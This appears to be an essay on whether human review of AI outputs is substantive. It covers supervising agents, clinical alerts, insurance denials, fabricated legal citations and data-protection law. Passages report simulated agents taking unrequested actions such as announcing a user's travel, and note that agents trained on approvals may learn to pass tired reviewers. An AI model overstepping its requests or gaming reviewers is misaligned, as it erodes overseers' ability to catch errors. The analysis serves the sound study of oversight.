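Even when an action is described clearly, the user still has to decide whether it goes too far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

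In some of the apparent misses, people may have knowingly allowed what the assistant did. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Setting rules may have made them feel protected already, although Yan didn't test that. Yan also assigned some late recruits to this group without randomising, so the groups may have differed from the start.

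### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied supervisors who had all the material they needed. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it had an obvious defect that failed the checks and was explained in a comment. Participants could read the requirements, edit the code and run it on their own inputs. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

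Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. In the easiest task, the agent's code for calculating customers' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

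The researchers traced what each participant did, which makes it possible to sort the 43 failures:

| What the participant did | Defects left in |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

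In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a specific risk. Asking the agent to "check" its code leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong, even though it feels like verification. These participants already had the requirements and the code, but they lacked a question that would expose the defect.

Participants rarely realised that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Eye-tracking and smartwatch data showed no reliable difference between successes and failures. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers would find more defects.

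Skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People did no better if they used agents more often.

Feedback may also have helped. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the last three, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. About the same share made extra checks in both halves, but in the second half more of them chose a test that could reveal the defect and recognised what it revealed. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, since one participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions".

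An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

A larger experiment also found that programmers had trouble recognising errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Acting on these judgements would have reduced the number of mistakes only if more than about a third of the assertions were wrong. Plain-language explanations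 brought no overall benefit.

### Logs, flowcharts and lists of assumptions

The full log of a longer task can contain evidence of an error but be too tedious to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

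In the first study, people supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants complained that the logs were long and repetitive.

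The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a single failed step can make the answer wrong even when the plan is reasonable.

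For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with an ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. It is possible to work out the counts in the table from the published averages:

| | Ordinary log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
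| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display. The small difference in overall accuracy comes from two right answers that people rejected when they had only the ordinary log. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but that could be chance in a study this small. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly less likely to be chance.

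The way the researchers built the list may explain the extra confidence. They followed the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick that looked like an independent check. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

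### Taking part in the work

A supervisor who takes part in the task may learn enough to notice errors that are hard to see afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that divides its work into steps a user can inspect and change. The 16 participants found errors that, according to the researchers, a review at the end would have missed.

Following an agent closely can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

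*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human in three experiments detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The human could have caught more, but the agents often corrected errors first. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the human could judge whether the results made physical sense.

Developers seem to do little supervision while an agent is working. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. The developers set limits and agreed plans with agents beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards, but rarely watched the steps in between, partly because they gave agents small tasks. People supervising longer tasks may behave differently. In the *Let the Agent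 Do It?* survey (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed changes step by step.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed for signs of trouble. They also tended to trust the agent most in areas they didn't know. The experiments give reasons to doubt these shortcuts, since the silent defects passed the checks and reasonable-looking plans led people to accept wrong answers. But reading everything is slow, especially for someone who didn't write the code, and one developer compared it to reading another person's handwriting.

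*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervision gets worse the longer people do it. Repeated approval requests wear down their attention, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that tired reviewers accept. The proposed remedies are regular practice without AI, planted errors, rotation between tasks, and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from.

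Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The experiments only partly support their larger claim. Skilled programmers did catch more defects, which fits the idea that losing skill would make supervision worse. But short sessions can't measure skill loss over months, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within one session. Some of the evidence for cognitive decline also comes from people using AI to write essays, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

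### Reviewers who know the project

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that human reviewers did much better than AI reviewers in one respect. It covers 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) involving files that tell coding agents how to behave. Automatic tests can't show whether an instruction in these files is necessary or complete, so someone has to judge it.

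| Subject of the comment | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule or file may be unwarranted | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Structure or formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% |

In 139 pull requests, both a human and an AI reviewed an instruction file that an AI had written. In 109 of these (78%), the human raised a concern that the AI reviewer had missed. The study doesn't report how often the AI raised a concern that the human had missed, so this result doesn't establish which was the better reviewer overall.

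These human reviewers raised missing content more often than any other concern, whereas doctors checking AI drafts overlooked many omissions. The most likely reason is that many of the reviewers had worked on the project. One wrote that a problem described in the text "shouldn't happen anymore" because the project had since adopted a new tool. Another spotted a reference to a directory that didn't exist and guessed which setup instructions it had come from. These reviewers could check the text against what they remembered instead of looking up each fact.

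The researchers also gave three AI reviewers the complete project files for 446 of the pull requests. The AIs raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that humans had raised. Missing context may still explain part of this gap, although Yang and colleagues say it can't. To prevent leaks, they had trimmed the project's history and turned off web access, and a project's files don't always record why its maintainers made a decision. Yang and colleagues themselves say that many of the concerns only humans raised require knowledge of how the project evolved. The test also didn't count valid concerns that only the AIs raised, and a second human might have raised only some of the concerns on the human list.

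Reviewers who know the project can use that knowledge only if they look at the instruction file. About 72% of the pull requests received no substantive comment on the instructions. Most of them also changed other files, and in 949 cases the reviewers commented only on other parts of the change. Of the pull requests reviewed only by humans, 27% received a substantive comment on the instruction file, compared with 40% of those reviewed only by an AI and 67% of those reviewed by both. Reviewers were not assigned at random, so the pull requests reviewed by both may simply have had more to criticise.

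## Records of approval steps in everyday use

Organisations that rely on a review step can usually count how often their reviewers approve, but they seldom know how many of the outputs were wrong. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 AI-drafted discharge letters, 40 of which contain an error, and both approve 95% of them:

| | Careful doctor | Careless doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters stopped, out of 40 | 36 | 2 |
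| Right letters stopped, out of 960 | 14 | 48 |
| Letters approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong letters approved | 4 | 38 |

A careless doctor who rejects one letter in 20 regardless of what is in it can have the same approval rate as a careful doctor. A manager who sees only the approval rates can't tell the two apart.

An approval rate can still put an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer has caught. If 4% of the letters are wrong and a doctor rejects only 1% of them all, she has caught at most a quarter of the errors. A very high approval rate is therefore a bad sign when other evidence shows that errors are common.

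### Doctors who override drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug could react with another one. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert. Overriding an irrelevant alert is the right response, but an override is wrongful if the patient needed the change.

Doctors override most alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For warnings about drug interactions, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, calculated an average of 79.8%. Such figures often serve as evidence of alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many useless warnings start to dismiss the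 useful ones as well. But the override rate is a poor guide to whether doctors are dismissing the wrong alerts, as three studies that checked patients' records illustrate:

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly doses, emergency department in Seoul | 92.9% | 96% |
| Kidney-related, American outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug interactions, American primary care | 60% | 68.2% |

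The first row comes from Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*; the second from Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*; and the third from Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*. The doctors in Seoul overrode the largest share of alerts and were most often right to do so. The comparison is rough because the Seoul study covered 20 alerts that doctors there often overrode, while the American studies concentrated on the doctors who overrode the most alerts. The assessors also used different standards, and those in Seoul often disagreed about whether a doctor's response had been appropriate.

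Park and colleagues also assessed whether each alert was relevant to the patient, and found that only 28 of the 382 were. The doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%), but also 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%). Since they heeded relevant alerts far more often than irrelevant ones, they were evidently reading some of the alerts.

The study's headline figure is that assessors judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. But so few of the alerts were worth heeding that a doctor who overrode every one without reading it would have scored 92.7%.

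Computer logs can mislead too. The logs recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted. When Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they found that in about 155 of these cases the doctor had cancelled the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. The same group had earlier reported an override rate of 61.9% based only on logs.

Inappropriate overrides seem to be dangerous. Poly and colleagues describe a study in intensive care that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of that gap may arise because assessors more readily call an override inappropriate when they can see that the patient was harmed. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at outcomes.

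The reasons that doctors type in when they override an alert don't settle the matter either. The most common reason is "will monitor", which assessors often accept as appropriate, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors then monitored the patient.

### Twenty years of marked mammograms

In the late 1990s, American radiologists were already using software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist read the images, reviewed every mark and made the decision.

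*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared results at 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could have been due to chance. The radiologists had apparently accepted enough false marks to send about three more of every 100 healthy women for further tests.

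*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), a later and larger study, found neither the extra false alarms nor any sign of a benefit. It analysed more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Specificity was about the same with and without the software, and sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower when they used it. They may have relied on the absence of a mark, as readers did in the later experiments with wrong AI advice, but the software was not randomly assigned, so the difference could have other causes.

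### Child-welfare workers with faulty risk scores

Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from official records. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", although a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed. A software fault created a natural experiment when some of the model's inputs came through as zero and some families got the wrong score.

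De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat under 34% of the right ones. The difference is real but modest, and on this measure alone the review would barely count as substantive.

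Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated about the same share of cases that should have had the mandatory label whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, readers missed many of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

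"Wrong" here means different from the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. The investigators' later findings are more convincing. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers had picked out families who seemed to need help.

The workers could do this because they had more information than the score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which were correct where the model had read entries as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start out with the score will be as good at reading the raw records. They also note that the tool gave no explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that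 they didn't need to look at the records.

The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. The same pattern would appear if they judged each case from the call and the records and gave the score only some weight. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they clearly gave the score some weight.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five people discussed 4,681 referrals, with one member usually looking up the records while another took notes. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could also consult the tool's score. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

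The teams did not simply follow the score, since they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that having a family's history condensed into a number gave them more time to discuss recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. They had to calculate this because the law and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide for a comparison group. The trial also didn't count how many misleading scores the teams overruled. It does show that people with discretion and records can protect children better when they also have a machine's prediction.

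### Who corrected the dictated notes

The figures quoted earlier from *For the record* on how much human review improves dictated notes come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, and two different people did the reviewing. Software turned a doctor's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared 217 notes with the original recordings at each stage:

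| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. The doctors then removed about half of what was left. These figures don't show that transcriptionists are better reviewers than doctors, because the doctors received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. But the transcriptionists worked from the recording, the complete source record for this task, and correcting text was their whole job. The doctors had their memory of the patient and of what they had said. Half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, and one waited 146 days.

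Some doctors seem to have signed without reading. Transcriptionists leave a visible blank for the doctor to fill in where they can't make out a word. Sixteen of the signed notes still had such blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Others read carefully, since doctors added information to 27% of the notes and deleted information from 17%.

In one published example, a doctor dictated a dose of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to be taken every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The instruction still read normally, but it now meant the patient should take the opioid around the clock. The study could detect this omission because the words were on the recording, but it couldn't detect anything a doctor forgot to dictate.

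### General practitioners and AI-written notes

Newer tools listen to the whole consultation and write the note, usually with no transcriptionist involved. The 7.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many errors remain when the doctor is the only reviewer.

Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK in August 2025, of whom 141 used an ambient AI tool. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. About 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. The GPs who correct little may have a more accurate tool or simpler patients, or they may not be reading closely. The survey results, like an approval rate, can't show which explanation is right. Half of the users thought the errors were minor or insignificant, but they could only rate the errors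 they had noticed.

GPs are better placed than most reviewers to catch errors because they took part in the conversation, but their main constraint is time. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note. At that rate, a GP who sees 26 patients a day would spend nearly two hours editing, and 92 of the 141 users saw at least that many. This might still be quicker than typing the notes, as 80% of users said the tool saved them time, but that much editing gives a busy GP a strong reason to skim.

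The GPs reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history. These consultations are also the hardest to remember in full. One GP complained that the notes "miss important bits", and another said they make every consultation look the same, so reviewing them means less.

### Drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern

Radiologists at Northwestern University's hospitals near Chicago used AI drafts for 11,980 X-ray exams between November 2023 and April 2024. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares these with the same number of exams that the same radiologists reported before they had the drafts. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists in a control group without drafts showed no such change.

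Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the exams without knowing which reports had started as drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy and didn't mark more omissions in the reports that began as drafts. This is better evidence than most organisations collect, because the reviewers could check each report against the images.

Later corrections are a second, weaker measure. The radiologists corrected 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of those written with drafts. With so few corrections, the true rate could have halved or doubled. The count also leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

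In the median chest report, the radiologists changed, added or removed the equivalent of about 31 words for every 100 in the draft. For other parts of the body, the median was about 63. Many of these changes were probably stylistic, but they make it unlikely that radiologists routinely signed the drafts without editing them.

The study doesn't report how often the drafts were wrong, but a test of whether they could flag a collapsed lung that needed urgent attention gives some indication. In the radiologists' final reports, 33 exams met the criteria. The AI had flagged 24 of them and written that the other nine showed no significant collapse, although the radiologists described eight of those nine collapses as small or uncertain. The test covered all 97,651 exams in the period, including many that radiologists reported without using the draft. It shows that the AI made errors worth catching,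 but not how people reacted to them.

A hospital could add a check by having someone report the same images without AI, as in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, where a senior radiologist then finalised the result. Any disagreement between the two reports would show the senior radiologist where to look. However, the extra reading takes more work than the AI saves.

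### Insurance claims denied in batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used to review claims at Cigna, a large American health insurer. PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to be denied. According to internal records, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

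Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx simply matches codes and uses no AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

No public figures show how many of the denials were wrong, so nobody can calculate a catch rate, but the time spent on each claim is still informative. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that reviewers can do their job only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, fits into their working hours. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At two minutes each, hardly enough to open a file, they would take 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 30 doctors for the two months.

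Cigna's defence could be correct even if the doctors' approval was nominal. If the code matching was nearly always right, few patients lost money unfairly, but the doctors' approval wasn't the reason, because a doctor who signs 50 denials at once can't stop a wrong one.

### Citations that nobody looked up

Some of the best-known failures of review involve errors that take a minute to find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting brief, which cited court decisions that did not exist. The colleague hadn't looked them up, but the other side's lawyers tried to and couldn't find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

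American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals found that a trial judge had signed such an order even though it relied on two cases that didn't exist. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI, cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judge was in much the same position as the doctor signing the discharge letter.

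Academic reviewers have missed the same kind of error. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted at two major computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

These cases can't show how often lawyers or judges check their citations, because briefs with correct citations don't make the news, and neither do false citations that nobody notices. But access to the source record isn't enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors, since everyone involved in the court cases could have searched a legal database.

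### Permission requests from coding agents

Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company presents this as a sign that people stop paying close attention.

That may well be true, but the number doesn't prove it, since nearly all of the requests may have been safe. Claude Code's users deny 7% of all requests, slightly less than the share of safe requests that the volunteers in the earlier approval experiment denied. But half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, which gave them more reason to be suspicious.

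Experienced users often stop approving requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approvals with closer supervision when it matters, but confirming this would require checking whether they interrupted when the agent was going wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that ask less often.

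### What separates the cases

The review steps that seem to have worked differ from the doubtful ones in several ways:

| Reviewers | Time | Source record | Power to say no | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare workers | Minutes | Heard the call, could open the records | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Not reported |
| Transcriptionists | Not reported | Worked from the recording | Could correct the text | Not reported |
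| Northwestern radiologists | 160 seconds on average | Had the images and the patient's history | Could rewrite the report | Occasional corrections |
| Cigna's doctors | 1.2 seconds on average | Reportedly left the files closed | Formally, yes | Appeals, which Cigna expected from about 5% of patients |
| Lawyers with invented citations | Days, in most cases | Had databases but didn't search them | Yes | From opponents or judges, if anyone noticed |
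| Users of coding agents | Not reported | See the request and can look further | Yes | Sometimes see the result |

The table compares a few cases that came to light for different reasons. Organisations that let researchers measure their reviewers are probably better run than average, while journalists and courts look into things that have gone wrong. The tasks also differ. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that any one feature caused a step to work or fail.

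Formal authority seems to explain little of the difference between the two groups. Everyone in the table could refuse, at least on paper, and the child-welfare workers did well even though some refusals needed a supervisor's consent. Feedback doesn't explain the difference either, because it was scarce or unrecorded nearly everywhere.

Time probably matters more, and the best evidence comes from patent offices. Research cited by Naito followed examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals with insurers because the same people changed their behaviour, though a promotion changes more than the time allowed. But time is not sufficient, since the lawyers had plenty and didn't use it to check.

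The successful reviewers also had to use the source record to do their job. A transcriptionist can't correct a transcript without listening to the recording, a radiologist looks at the X-ray with or without a draft, and the hotline workers had taken the call before the score appeared. But Cigna's doctors and the lawyers could complete their task without opening the material that would have shown them an error.

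## How to tell a substantive approval from a nominal one

Nearly all the reviewers in those records, including Cigna's doctors, had the formal power to refuse. A law that requires only this power will therefore accept many nominal approvals. European and British rules require more, but they still focus on the reviewer's position and rarely mention how many errors she has to catch.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

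Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Rijo writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The restriction doesn't apply if staff really review the output, so companies have a reason to claim that theirs do. EU data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines. The guidelines, as quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture". They also require the reviewer to be competent and to consider all the relevant data.

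In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice looked at what happened to applicants. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

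That is a test of results, but it measures how closely banks follow the score, not how well they check it. It therefore has the same weakness as an approval rate.

Regulators have an easier case when no human reviewed the decision. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically suspending drivers' accounts, citing a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Euronext reports that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

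The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. A compromise draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, seems to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

The UK has already replaced its version of the article. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since February 2026, organisations may take most such decisions as long as they inform people and let them respond, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can by regulation. Its test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision there counts as entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence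 it, so a decision that someone signs unread would not count.

Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, be able to change it, have suitable training and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks aren't enough. In November 2026, the ICO's successor, the Information Commission's Office, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

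The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan did far worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of training. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work.

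A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

The clearest test of results comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of the decisions. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The rules and guidance compare as follows:

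| Rule or guidance | Reviewer's power and competence | Results |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Competence and use of all relevant data | No required catch rate |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not decisive | How often a low score leads to refusal |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Aims to minimise risks, but sets no catch rate |
| UK draft guidance | Training, discretion and authority in every case | Review must be able to change the outcome |
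| EDPS (not binding) | Authority, expertise and time | Review must improve decisions |

A hospital could meet most of the requirements in the middle column and still have doctors who miss two-thirds of the errors. The requirements are nevertheless useful, because a reviewer without authority or access to the data can't do well on any measure of results. They are also much easier for a regulator to check than results are.

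### The dispute over requiring human review

One argument for mandatory review is that people can notice what a system wasn't built to consider. The Dutch authority gives the example of software that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a manager would quickly see that he had been at the dentist. An algorithm can also flag an ordinary payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma that a person would recognise as a typing error. Review also keeps someone answerable, so a person who has lost a benefit or a job can ask an official for reasons and dispute them.

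Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people can't do the oversight the policies assume, and that the policies therefore do harm by giving governments a false sense of security about flawed tools and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

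Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator gets the blame but may have had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, which the light couldn't show, yet much of the early blame fell on the operators.

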